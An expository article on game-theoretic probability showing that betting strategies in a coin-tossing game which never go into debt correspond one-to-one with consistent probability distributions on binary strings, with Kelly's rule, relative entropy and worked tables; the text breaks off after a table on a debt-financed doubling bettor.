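# Betting strategies that never go into debt as descriptions of probability distributions on binary sequences

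## The coin-betting game and the rule that capital never goes negative

Game-theoretic probability is an approach to the foundations of probability that starts from betting. The standard approach, which Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933, starts with a probability measure, and its theorems describe what happens with high probability under that measure. In the game-theoretic approach, a player bets at stated prices, and the theorems describe how much money he can make without risking ruin. In *Probability and Finance as a Game*, the opening chapter of the book that gave the approach its present form, Shafer and Vovk (2001) picture this player as an imaginary scientist who tests a theory by betting play money at the odds it implies.

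The simplest game of this kind is a bet on a coin. The bettor starts with a little money, may bet on every toss, and may never go into debt. Any complete plan for betting under that rule is equivalent to a probability distribution. One can compute a probability for every finite sequence of heads and tails from the plan, and recover the plan from those probabilities. The algebra is elementary, but this equivalence holds only if the game has exactly the right rules.

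### One round of the game

There are two players, Skeptic, who bets, and Reality, who decides how each toss comes out. Before play begins they know a number ρ, strictly between 0 and 1, which stays the same throughout. Skeptic starts with capital K = 1. Each round then has three steps, here in the form that Takeuchi, Kumon and Takemura (2008), in *Multistep Bayesian strategy in coin-tossing games and its application to asset trading*, give them:

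1. Skeptic announces a real number M.
2. Reality announces x, which is 1 for heads or 0 for tails.
3. Skeptic's capital changes from K to K + M(x − ρ).

The formula in the third step is easiest to understand as a purchase of tickets, as Kumon, Takemura and Takeuchi interpret it in *Capital process and optimality properties of a Bayesian Skeptic in coin-tossing games*. A ticket costs ρ and pays 1 if the toss is heads and nothing if it is tails, so its owner gains 1 − ρ on heads and loses ρ on tails. Skeptic buys M tickets, where M need not be a whole number.

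Suppose a ticket costs 0.20 and Skeptic, with his initial capital of 1, buys 1.25 tickets for 0.25. If the toss is tails, he has 0.75 left. If it is heads, the tickets pay 1.25 and he has 2.

M may also be negative, in which case Skeptic sells tickets. With M = −0.5, he takes in 0.10 and must pay out 0.50 if heads comes up, so he ends with 0.60 after heads and 1.10 after tails. This is a bet on tails, with the same result as buying half of a ticket that costs 0.80 and pays 1 on tails. In general, selling a heads ticket at ρ is equivalent to buying a tails ticket at 1 − ρ.

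Other versions of the game differ only in bookkeeping. In the fair-coin game in *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers* (Shafer and Vovk, 2001), a ticket is free, pays 1 on heads and costs its holder 1 on tails. One such ticket gives the same net result as two of the tickets above bought at one half each.

Reality moves second, after seeing M. She can answer with tails whenever Skeptic buys and with heads whenever he sells, so no way of betting guarantees him a profit. The rules don't require her to play this way or any other. Shafer and Vovk stress that Reality may be a cunning opponent or may be just a name for the list of outcomes that occurred, in which case it makes no sense to ask what she would have done had Skeptic bet differently. So ρ is only a price. The game does not require an actual coin, or one that tends to fall heads with frequency ρ.

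### Strategies and capital processes

A *string* is a finite record of the outcomes so far, such as 110 for heads, heads, tails. The strings s1 and s0 are s with heads or tails, respectively, added at the end. The empty string ∅ is the record before the first toss. A *strategy* for Skeptic is a rule that assigns a number of tickets M(s) to every string s.

A strategy specifies a bet for every string of earlier outcomes. There is one string of length zero, two of length one and four of length two, so a strategy for the first three tosses consists of seven numbers. Skeptic uses only three of them in any actual game. The other four, which are also part of the strategy, are the bets he would have made had the coin fallen differently.

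Once the strategy is given, so is Skeptic's money after every string. Write K(s) for it. Then K(∅) = 1, and the formula for a single round gives

K(s1) = K(s) + M(s)(1 − ρ),  K(s0) = K(s) − M(s)ρ.

The function K is the *capital process* of the strategy. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives K(s1) − K(s0) = M(s), so the capital after every string determines every bet.

In one small strategy at the price ρ = 0.2, Skeptic makes the bet worked out above, buys heavily if the first toss is heads, and otherwise does nothing.

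| String s | Capital K(s) | Tickets M(s) for the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 11 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 00 | 0.75 | 0 |

After any longer string, Skeptic again buys nothing. If the first toss is tails, he never buys the five tickets he would have bought after heads, and an onlooker can't learn that he would have. A second Skeptic who planned to buy eight tickets after heads would leave the same record. Dimitrov and Shafer (2025), in *The martingale index*, encounter the same difficulty with traders and businesses, because even a complete history of someone's decisions follows only one path and doesn't show how that person would have acted had things gone differently. So a probability distribution corresponds to a whole strategy rather than to a betting record.

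### Prudence and the size of a bet

A strategy is *prudent* if its capital satisfies K(s) ≥ 0 for every string s that Reality might produce. Shafer and Vovk call this requirement Skeptic's "collateral duty". In their games, Skeptic loses if he goes into debt, so a strategy that could put him there after even one string is defective, because Reality can produce that string.

Prudence is a condition on infinitely many strings, but one can check it one bet at a time. Suppose Skeptic has K before a toss. If heads comes he will have K + M(1 − ρ), and this is at least zero only if M ≥ −K/(1 − ρ). If tails comes he will have K − Mρ, and this is at least zero only if M ≤ K/ρ. Together,

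−K/(1 − ρ) ≤ M ≤ K/ρ.

A strategy is prudent if it stays within these limits at every string, because its capital starts at 1 and no permitted bet can take it below zero. If it exceeds a limit at some string, one of the two outcomes of the next toss puts it in debt.

The upper limit is the number of heads tickets Skeptic can buy with all his capital, since M tickets cost Mρ. The lower limit is set by the number of tails tickets he can buy at 1 − ρ each, because selling a heads ticket is equivalent to buying a tails ticket. At a price of 0.2 and with capital 1, he may buy up to 5 heads tickets or sell up to 1.25. His capital becomes 5 if he buys 5 and the coin lands heads, or 1.25 if he sells 1.25 and it lands tails, and either bet leaves him with nothing if he loses.

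The limits also cap Skeptic's winnings, since heads can multiply his capital by at most 1/ρ and tails by at most 1/(1 − ρ). The most he could hold after two heads is 25, and to reach the maximum he must stake everything on the correct side each time. Kumon and colleagues reject this maximum as a standard of good play because Skeptic has to choose before Reality does.

If Skeptic has lost everything, then K = 0 and both limits are zero, so he can only bet M = 0. His capital therefore stays at zero after every later toss. Takeuchi and colleagues say that he cannot play any more. Kumon and colleagues exclude this case by making both inequalities strict, which amounts to counting zero capital as bankruptcy. Allowing zero capital is better for the match with probabilities, because the strings of probability zero are the strings after which Skeptic has no capital.

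Without the ban on debt, the game would be barely worth analysing, because Skeptic could double his money on every infinite sequence except the one that is all tails. If the price is one half and he starts with 1, he can buy 2 tickets, then 4, then 8, doubling his bet after every loss until he wins once. His capital falls to 0 after one tails, −2 after two, −6 after three, and 2 − 2ⁿ after n in a row. The first heads, whenever it comes, brings his capital to exactly 2. Dimitrov and Shafer trace the appeal of the old casino systems to this kind of scheme and observe that only the bar on drawing further capital keeps such a player from making money for sure. A prudent Skeptic who begins in the same way must stop after the first tails, because his capital is then 0.

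If heads comes first, though, the doubler never owes anything. A strategy is prudent only if its capital never goes negative on any string, so staying out of debt on one sequence doesn't prove that it is prudent.

The rule needs some lower bound on Skeptic's capital that he knows in advance, but zero is mainly a convenient choice. Shafer and Vovk point out that letting Skeptic borrow up to a fixed amount β has the same effect as raising his initial capital from 1 to 1 + β. Counting the credit as capital and dividing all amounts by 1 + β gives the original game.

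### Probability distributions on strings

The other half of the match is a probability distribution on sequences of heads and tails. The sequences may go on for ever, but the definition that Takeuchi and colleagues use mentions only finite strings. For each length n there is a probability distribution on the 2ⁿ strings of that length, and the distributions for different lengths must agree with one another:

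Q(s) = Q(s0) + Q(s1) for every string s,

with Q(∅) = 1. The probability of starting with s has to equal the probability of starting with s and then tails, plus the probability of starting with s and then heads. A collection of distributions with this property is a *consistent family*. Probability theory usually goes further and extends such a family to a measure on sets of infinite sequences, but Takeuchi and colleagues note that they have no need of that step.

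Two consistent families, as far as the second toss, look like this:

| String s | Q(s) | P(s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 01 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 00 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

In the column for Q, the entries for 11 and 10 add up to 0.40, which is the entry for 1, and the entries for 01 and 00 add up to 0.60, which is the entry for 0. It is not enough for the four two-toss probabilities to sum to 1. If Q(10) were 0.20 and Q(00) were 0.44, they would still sum to 1, but the two-toss distribution would give heads on the first toss a probability of 0.44, while the one-toss distribution gives it 0.40.

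The column for P shows the *price distribution*, which treats the price as a probability. Under this distribution, the tosses are independent and each is heads with probability ρ, here 0.2, so two heads have probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Takeuchi and colleagues call it the risk neutral measure, a term from finance. It is calculated from the prices, and using it does not assume that Reality draws her moves from it.

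### From von Mises to the 2008 appendix

The rule that a gambler may not go into debt came out of a dispute over what makes a sequence random. In 1919 the applied mathematician Richard von Mises proposed to found probability on individual infinite sequences, which he called collectives. In a collective of heads and tails, the proportion of heads approaches a limit, and it approaches the same limit in any subsequence picked out by a selection rule, which includes or excludes each toss based only on the tosses before it. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009) illustrates the second requirement with the sequence 101010… Half its terms are heads, but someone who bets only on every other toss can win each time. Von Mises wanted to rule out all such systems for beating the odds. Taken literally, his requirement ruled out too much, since for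 any sequence some rule happens to select just the heads. Abraham Wald showed in the 1930s that the contradiction disappears if one admits only countably many selection rules.

Von Mises's gambler chooses when to bet but not how much. Bienvenu and Shen (2018), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, recast his requirement as a casino game in which the player starts with nothing, bets a dollar or sits out each round, and may run up any debt. She wins if her capital divided by the number of games does not tend to zero. They find this game rather unnatural, understandably, since a player who never went into debt and whose capital grew slowly but without limit would not count as a winner.

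Jean Ville, a French student who was in Vienna when Wald presented his ideas, changed how the gambler bets. In *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville*, written in 1955, Ville (2009) recalls being struck by Laplace's result that a bettor who knows a coin is biased, but not which way, can still gain an advantage over two tosses by spreading his stakes well. Ville therefore let the player start with one unit of money and redistribute it before each toss based on the earlier ones. The player can stake anywhere from none to all of his current capital on heads or tails, which gives the same limits on M as those derived above.

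Ville announced the idea in a short note in 1936 and published the full theory in his 1939 thesis and book, including a theorem that such gamblers can rule out every property of probability zero, which selection rules cannot. He also saw that a strategy and its starting capital determine the capital process, and vice versa, and he moved the old casino word *martingale* from the strategies to the capital processes. Few people followed him, and von Mises admitted that he did not understand the theory. Joseph Doob understood it and made martingales a leading tool of measure-theoretic probability, but according to Bienvenu and colleagues, Ville's use of them to define random sequences had been forgotten by the 1950s.

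Shafer and Vovk returned to the betting game in 2001 and credit Ville's book with the game's most essential elements. They named the players Skeptic and Reality and added a third, Forecaster, who sets the prices. Forecaster has nothing to do when the price is constant, but in the coin game of *Convergence of random series and the rate of convergence* (Miyabe and Takemura, 2011), he announces a new price every round.

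Kumon and two colleagues established the match between strategies and distributions in two parts. They first started from a probability distribution, found the strategy that suits it, and expressed the strategy's capital in terms of the probabilities, in a form that Vovk had suggested to one of them at a conference on learning theory. In the appendix to their 2008 paper, they gave the converse and stated the full result, that prudent strategies correspond one-to-one with consistent families of probability distributions on finite strings. The strategy tabulated earlier and the family Q in the second table are one such pair. *A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments* (2026) applies the game to a class of experiments in quantum physics and has Skeptic announce a probability distribution for Reality's next move instead of a number of tickets.

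## From a probability distribution to a betting strategy

Suppose Skeptic has a consistent family Q and wants to bet by it. After any string s with Q(s) > 0, the conditional probability of heads on the next toss is

q(s) = Q(s1)/Q(s).

This number is the *forecast* after s. By consistency, the conditional probability of tails is Q(s0)/Q(s) = 1 − q(s). The construction works the same way whether Q is Skeptic's honest opinion or something he made up.

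### Splitting the capital

The simplest way to bet by Q is to spend everything on every toss, in the proportions of the forecast. With capital K, Skeptic spends qK on heads tickets at ρ each and (1 − q)K on tails tickets at 1 − ρ each. He then holds qK/ρ heads tickets and (1 − q)K/(1 − ρ) tails tickets. Each winning ticket pays 1, so

K(s1) = K(s) · q/ρ,  K(s0) = K(s) · (1 − q)/(1 − ρ).

Each outcome multiplies the bettor's capital by the outcome's forecast probability under Q, divided by its price. This ratio is never negative, so the strategy is prudent for any Q.

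In the game as stated, however, Skeptic announces a single number M. Since buying a tails ticket is equivalent to selling a heads ticket, that number is

M = qK/ρ − (1 − q)K/(1 − ρ) = K(q − ρ)/(ρ(1 − ρ)).

This is the stake formula of Kumon and colleagues. Skeptic buys if his forecast is above the price, sells if it is below, and does nothing if the two are equal. As q runs from 0 to 1, M runs from −K/(1 − ρ) to K/ρ, which is exactly the range of stakes a prudent strategy can use.

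The small strategy tabulated in the previous section follows this formula. The price there was 0.2 and the first forecast was 0.4, so Skeptic spends 0.40 on two heads tickets and 0.60 on three quarters of a tails ticket, a net purchase of 1.25 heads tickets. After heads, he has 2 and the forecast is 0.24/0.40 = 0.6, so M = 2 × 0.4/0.16 = 5. After tails, the forecast is 0.12/0.60 = 0.2, which equals the price, so he stops betting.

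The shares q and 1 − q don't depend on the price, although M does. Kelly emphasized in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) that the gambler ignores the posted odds in placing his bets. He also saw that this requires a bookmaker who takes no cut, because otherwise offsetting bets on heads and tails lose money. If heads and tails tickets cost 0.55 each, for example, the pair costs 1.10 but pays only 1. Under Kelly's rule for this case, a gambler with a forecast of 0.6 stakes a ninth of his capital on heads and keeps the rest in cash, while one with any forecast between 0.45 and 0.55 doesn't bet. Many distributions would then lead to the same strategy, so the exact match between distributions and strategies depends on Skeptic's being able to buy and sell at the same price.

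### Capital as a ratio of probabilities

To find Skeptic's capital after several tosses, multiply the factors. After 110 it is

K(110) = [q(∅)/ρ] · [q(1)/ρ] · [(1 − q(11))/(1 − ρ)].

The numerators are Q(1), Q(11)/Q(1) and Q(110)/Q(11), and in their product everything cancels except Q(110). The denominators multiply to ρ²(1 − ρ), which is the probability of 110 under the price distribution P. The same cancellation works for every string, so

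K(s) = Q(s)/P(s).

If a string has probability zero under Q, one of the factors multiplied to reach it is zero, so Skeptic has no capital left and needs no forecast. Takeuchi and colleagues observe that he can keep playing exactly as long as the conditional probability exists.

Kumon and colleagues prove the formula by induction on the number of tosses. They subtract the price ρ from the coding used here, so heads is 1 − ρ and tails is −ρ, and they write the change in capital as Mx rather than M(x − ρ).

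Statisticians call Q(s)/P(s) a *likelihood ratio*. It compares the probabilities of the same data under two hypotheses, and here it is also how much money Skeptic has after the tosses s. If Skeptic has turned 1 into 20, the tosses so far were 20 times as probable under Q as under P.

The formula can also be read as a single large bet. If a ticket that pays 1 on heads costs ρ, a promise to pay 1 if the first two tosses are both heads costs ρ², because Skeptic can spend ρ² on the first toss and, if it lands heads, use the resulting ρ to buy one ticket for the second. In general, a promise to pay 1 on the string s costs P(s). Skeptic could therefore divide his initial capital among all 2ⁿ strings of length n, putting Q(s) on each string s, and he would hold Q(s)/P(s) promises on the string that occurs. Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, make this point about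 repeated horse races with the same stakes and odds each time. The cancellation above shows that it also holds in the coin game when the forecasts change with the record.

### A two-toss example

Let ρ = 1/2, and let Q give heads a probability of 0.6 on the first toss. On the second toss the probability is 0.8 if the first was heads and 0.25 if it was tails, so the coin tends to repeat itself. Skeptic's bets are:

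| Record s | Capital | Forecast q | Spent on heads | Spent on tails | Net tickets M | Capital if heads | Capital if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 1.44 | 1.92 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The probabilities of the strings 11, 10, 01 and 00 under Q are 0.48, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.30. Under P each has probability 1/4, so the formula gives final capitals of 1.92, 0.48, 0.40 and 1.20, as in the table. Skeptic ends with different amounts after 10 and 01, even though both contain one head, because Q depends on the order of the outcomes.

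The four capitals average 1. This is true of any Q, since the average of Q(s)/P(s), weighted by P(s), is the sum of the Q(s), which is 1. If P described the coin correctly, Skeptic could expect neither gain nor loss.

### Kelly's rule

Kelly's argument for splitting capital in the proportions of Q came from communication theory. He imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams over a noisy private wire and can still bet on them at even money. Each message is right with probability q > 1/2. The gambler maximises his expected capital by staking everything on every game, but then the first wrong message ruins him, and if he plays indefinitely, a wrong message will come with probability one. Kelly instead had him maximise the expected logarithm of his capital.

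In the coin game, let α = M/K be the number of tickets per unit of capital. Skeptic then wants the α that maximises

q log(1 + α(1 − ρ)) + (1 − q) log(1 − αρ).

This function is concave, so for a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 its maximum is where the derivative is zero:

q(1 − ρ)/(1 + α(1 − ρ)) = (1 − q)ρ/(1 − αρ).

Cross-multiplying and collecting terms leaves α = (q − ρ)/(ρ(1 − ρ)), which is the stake formula again. (If q is 0 or 1, the best α is the corresponding limit of the prudent range.)

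The result extends to n tosses because the logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum. The limits on M are proportional to capital, so the bet on one toss doesn't affect which factors are available on the next, provided Skeptic still has some money. Kumon and colleagues therefore solve for the last toss first and work backward, finding the same rule at every step. Takeuchi and colleagues state that no other strategy has a higher expected log capital under Q after n tosses. The stake formula doesn't contain n, so Skeptic doesn't need to know when play will stop.

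Kelly treated only independent outcomes and compared his gambler only with others who divide their money in some fixed way. *On Directed Information and Gambling* (2008) allows dependent outcomes in horse races and finds that betting in proportion to the conditional probabilities gives the highest growth rate over any finite number of races.

Kelly chose the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it. He insisted that the choice had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. He gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler's gains add up rather than multiply, so he should put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return.

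In the two-toss example, a Skeptic who wanted the highest expected capital under Q would stake everything on heads both times. He would have a 0.48 probability of finishing with 4 and would otherwise finish with nothing. His expected capital would be 1.92, compared with about 1.38 under Kelly's rule, but his expected log capital would be minus infinity. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) gives a reason to avoid such bets in statistics. Successive researchers may combine their evidence by multiplying their betting results, and if one result is zero, the product stays zero however well later bets do.

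Kumon and colleagues conclude that this optimality is in a sense trivial and that the important matter is the choice of Q. They rate a strategy by its weighted average log capital over all strings of length n. The weights can be scaled to sum to 1, which makes them a probability distribution, whether or not anyone believes it. If all the weight is on one string, the best strategy is to bet everything on that string, a standard of play they had already rejected. The correspondence doesn't depend on this optimality, because the stake formula and K = Q/P follow from splitting the capital, without using logarithms.

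### The cost of betting by another distribution

Suppose now that Skeptic bets by a distribution R while someone evaluates his prospects under Q. His capital is R(s)/P(s). Had he bet by Q, it would have been Q(s)/P(s). The difference between the two log capitals is log(Q(s)/R(s)), and its average under Q is

D(Q‖R) = Σ Q(s) log(Q(s)/R(s)),

where the sum runs over the strings of length n. This is the *relative entropy* of Q from R, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Strings with Q(s) = 0 contribute nothing. If R(s) = 0 for some string with Q(s) > 0, the relative entropy is infinite, and a Skeptic who bets by R risks ruin on a string that could occur under Q. The prices have cancelled, so the cost of using the wrong distribution is the same whatever the tickets cost.

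Since log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, the average under Q of log(R(s)/Q(s)) is at most the average of R(s)/Q(s) − 1, which is at most zero. So D(Q‖R) ≥ 0, and it is zero only if R and Q agree on every string of length n. Ramdas and Wang use this argument to prove that the likelihood ratio is the unique log-optimal bet. The argument requires no calculus, but it does require every rival strategy to come from some distribution R, which is the other half of the correspondence.

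Suppose that under R the tosses of the coin above are independent, each with probability 0.6 of heads. A Skeptic who uses R has the correct probability for the first toss but misses the coin's tendency to repeat itself.

| String | Q | R | Capital betting by Q | Capital betting by R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 1.92 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
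| 00 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 1.20 | 0.64 |

With natural logarithms, the expected log capital under Q is 0.188 for a Skeptic who bets by Q and 0.032 for one who bets by R. The difference, 0.156, is D(Q‖R). We can also compute it one toss at a time by weighting the relative entropy between the two forecasts after each record by the probability of that record, then adding the results. The first toss adds nothing because both forecasts are 0.6. For the second toss, the relative entropy is 0.092 after heads and 0.253 after tails, which adds 0.6 × 0.092 + 0.4 × 0.253 = 0.156.

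Someone who never bets is betting by P, and his log capital stays at zero. Under Q, then, the expected log capital of a Skeptic who bets by Q is D(Q‖P), and that of one who bets by R is

D(Q‖P) − D(Q‖R).

Arcos and colleagues write the growth of a gambler's wealth as a difference of this kind. It is positive only if R is closer to Q in relative entropy than the prices are. Skeptic can therefore lose money even when he is right that a ticket is underpriced. Suppose a coin's tosses are independent, a heads ticket costs 0.5, Q gives heads probability 0.6, and Skeptic bets as if that probability were 0.9. He is right that heads is underpriced, and his expected capital under Q grows by 16% per toss. But heads multiplies his capital by 1.8 and tails by 0.2, so ten tosses with six heads leave him with about 0.05 times his initial capital. Betting by 0.6 would have left him with 1.22 times that capital.

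The order of Q and R in D(Q‖R) matters because the average is taken under Q. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) extends Kelly's analysis from gambling to populations, and relative entropy is again the additional loss from acting on wrongly estimated frequencies.

### Rivals with other aims

A Skeptic who bets by Q has the highest expected log capital under Q, but he may still be likely to finish behind a particular rival. In the two-toss example, suppose a rival bets nothing on the string 01 and stakes a ninth more than the Skeptic on each of the other three strings. Under Q, the rival loses everything with probability 0.10 and finishes ahead of the Skeptic with probability 0.90.

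The rival can't get far ahead of Skeptic with high probability. If he bets by R, the ratio of his capital to Skeptic's is R(s)/Q(s). The average of this ratio under Q is a sum of probabilities R(s), so it is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance under Q that he has at least c times as much as Skeptic is at most 1/c. *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (2024) treats the bound on the average ratio as the first-order condition for log-optimality. If Skeptic moved a small share of his initial capital to the rival's strategy, his expected log capital would change at a rate equal to the average ratio minus 1, which is never positive, so no such move helps.

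Ramdas (2026), in *Competitive optimality in testing by betting via Bell-Cover randomization*, shows that the bound is also equivalent to a guarantee about winning head to head. Before play begins, Skeptic exchanges his 1 for a random amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and then bets by Q. Under Q, he finishes ahead of any rival with probability at least one half, as long as the rival's choices don't depend on the draw. Against the rival who gives up 01, the probability is exactly one half. Ramdas stresses, though, that the draw lowers expected log capital. The loss is 0.31, more than the 0.188 that Skeptic expected to gain from the two tosses.

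Economists had a broader objection. According to Arcos and colleagues, Paul Samuelson criticised Kelly's criterion as a special case because the logarithm is only one of many utility functions and people differ in how much risk they will accept. Arcos and colleagues agree that, over a finite number of bets, a gambler has to choose between a larger gain and a better chance of getting it. They find that the best bets for a range of such preferences still have the proportional form, but with Q replaced by a distribution proportional to Q^η P^(1−η). Setting η = 1 gives Kelly's rule, and η = 0 gives no bet. At a forecast of 0.6 and a price of 0.5, a gambler with η = 1/2 buys 0.20 tickets per unit of capital instead of 0.40, the same number that Kelly's rule gives for a forecast of about 0.55.

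## From a betting strategy back to a probability distribution

A Skeptic who bets by a distribution Q has capital K(s) = Q(s)/P(s) after every string s. Most gamblers don't start from a distribution, though. They buy one ticket on every toss, or raise their bets after a loss, or follow a hunch about streaks. If such a gambler has a complete prudent strategy, we can work out his capital after every string and solve the same formula for Q:

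Q(s) = K(s)P(s).

The probability of a string is the capital Skeptic would have after it, multiplied by the string's probability under the price distribution P. In the small strategy tabulated earlier, for example, Skeptic has capital 6 after the string 11, and P(11) is 0.04, so Q(11) is 0.24. The same calculation for the other strings gives the rest of the probabilities in the family Q that went with that strategy.

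*A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* (Shafer, 2010) uses this definition to explain statistical tests. A statistician who tests P by betting against it with 1 unit at risk ends with capital K(y) when the outcome is y. According to Shafer, the choice of bet implicitly specifies an alternative hypothesis, Q(y) = K(y)P(y), which the statistician could adopt if P fails. In the coin game, y can be the record of the first n tosses. Skeptic also has a capital after every shorter record, so the probabilities for different lengths must be consistent with each other.

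### Why the result is a distribution

Each property of a consistent family comes from a different rule of the game.

Q(∅) = 1 because Skeptic starts with a capital of 1 and P(∅) = 1. If he started with 5, the weights for each length would add up to 5, and we would have to divide them by 5 to get probabilities. *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales* therefore states only that a non-negative martingale is a multiple of a ratio of two probability measures.

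Prudence makes every Q(s) non-negative, because K(s) ≥ 0 and P(s) > 0.

Consistency comes from the fair price. If we weight Skeptic's two possible capitals after the next toss by the prices of the two outcomes, the bet cancels, whatever its size:

ρK(s1) + (1 − ρ)K(s0) = ρ[K(s) + M(s)(1 − ρ)] + (1 − ρ)[K(s) − M(s)ρ] = K(s).

Multiplying both sides by P(s) gives Q(s1) + Q(s0) = Q(s), because P(s1) = ρP(s) and P(s0) = (1 − ρ)P(s). The probability of each string is therefore the sum of the probabilities of its two continuations, so the probabilities of the 2ⁿ strings of length n add up to Q(∅), which is 1.

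Takeuchi and colleagues build the same Q one toss at a time. For the first bet M, they set Q(1) = ρ(1 + M(1 − ρ)) and Q(0) = (1 − ρ)(1 − Mρ), and they continue in the same way with M/K in place of M. The small strategy's first bet is 1.25 tickets at 0.2, so Q(1) = 0.2 × (1 + 1.25 × 0.8) = 0.4.

The same multiplication works for a single bet on an outcome that varies continuously. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, consider a non-negative payoff E that costs 1 and has expected value 1 under a probability density p. The product of E and p is then also a density. If the expected value is less than 1, the product leaves some probability unassigned. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, assign the missing probability to outcomes that have probability zero under P, and add a new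 outcome if there are none. No probability is missing in the coin game, because the expected value of Skeptic's capital under P is always exactly 1.

### Reading the forecast from the bet

As long as Skeptic has some money, the implied forecast after s is

q(s) = Q(s1)/Q(s) = ρK(s1)/K(s) = ρ + ρ(1 − ρ)M(s)/K(s).

To calculate it, we need only the price, Skeptic's capital and his current bet.

The formula is easier to use in terms of the share of his capital that Skeptic spends. If he spends a share f on heads tickets and keeps the rest in cash, then M = fK/ρ and

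q = ρ + (1 − ρ)f.

If a bettor spends a share f of his money on heads tickets, his forecast probability of heads lies a fraction f of the way from the ticket price ρ up to 1. If he spends a share g on tails tickets instead, his forecast is ρ(1 − g), which lies a fraction g of the way from ρ down to 0.

A Skeptic who spends a quarter of his capital on heads at a price of 0.2 therefore has a forecast of 0.4. The forecast exceeds the 0.25 he spent because keeping the other 0.75 in cash has the same effect as buying 0.75 heads tickets for 0.15 and 0.75 tails tickets for 0.60. Exactly one ticket in each heads-tails pair pays out, so the pairs return 0.75 whatever the outcome. In effect he has put 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40 on heads and 0.60 on tails. *Conditional normality and finite-state dimensions revisited* (2024) describes the correspondence for a fair coin in the same way, with a gambler who divides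 his capital between the two outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

### The two conversions undo each other

We can now go from a distribution to a strategy and from a strategy to a distribution. To show that the match is one-to-one, we have to check that doing one and then the other returns the distribution or strategy we started with.

Start with a consistent family Q. The strategy that bets by it has capital Q(s)/P(s), and multiplying by P(s) gives Q(s) again.

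We can also start with a prudent strategy whose capital process is K and define Q = KP. A second Skeptic who bets by this Q has capital Q(s)/P(s) = K(s) after every string s. The number of tickets bought after s is always K(s1) − K(s0), so both Skeptics make the same bets. This makes the correspondence between prudent strategies and consistent families one-to-one.

The argument divides by P(s), so every string must have positive probability at the stated prices. A constant price strictly between 0 and 1 ensures this.

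Takeuchi and colleagues call the inverse relation obvious from their construction. Mathematicians who study random sequences also knew the result. Bienvenu and Shen state that every martingale is a ratio of two measures, whether the coin is fair or biased, and *Computable randomness and betting for computable probability spaces* (2012) calls the fair-coin version well known. The 2012 paper adds that the conversion is computable. Given programs that calculate P and Skeptic's capital for any string to any desired accuracy, one can write a program that does the same for Q. Conversely, if P is positive on every string, one can use programs for P and Q to write one for the capital.

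The correspondence between strategies and distributions also supplies the missing step in the relative-entropy argument for Kelly's rule, by showing that every prudent rival bets according to some distribution R, even if he has never thought about probabilities.

### The flat bettor

Suppose that a ticket costs 1/2 and that Skeptic starts with 1 and buys one ticket in each of two rounds, whatever happens.

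| String s | P(s) | Capital K(s) | Q(s) | Forecast for the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | |
| 01 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | |
| 00 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | |

This bettor's implied forecast for the second toss is 2/3 after heads and 1 after tails, even though he seems to ignore the first toss by buying one ticket either way. The ticket always costs 1/2, which is half of his initial capital, a third of his capital after heads, and all of it after tails. To keep his forecast at 3/4, he would have to spend half of his capital each time, which means buying 1.5 tickets after heads and 0.5 after tails.

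We can explain why tails on the first toss makes him certain of heads on the second by dividing his money between two envelopes, one for each toss. He puts 0.50 in each envelope and bets it all on heads when that envelope's toss comes. The first envelope corresponds to a distribution in which the first toss is sure to be heads and the second is fair. The second corresponds to a distribution in which the first toss is fair and the second is sure to be heads. Q is the average of these two distributions. If the first toss is tails, the first envelope is empty, and all his remaining money is in the second envelope, which he bets on heads.

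He could continue this way for as long as he can afford a ticket. His capital K would be 1 plus half the lead of heads over tails, and his forecast for heads would be 1/2 + 1/(4K), which is 5/8 after the sequence 11. He would run out of money as soon as tails led by two. His implied distribution therefore gives probability zero to tails ever leading by two, although this eventually happens with probability one when the coin is fair.

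### Negative weights from debt

The doubling bettor described earlier borrows to keep playing. A ticket again costs 1/2. He buys two for the first toss, stops if he wins, and otherwise buys four for the second.

| String s | P(s) | Capital K(s) | K(s)P(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |

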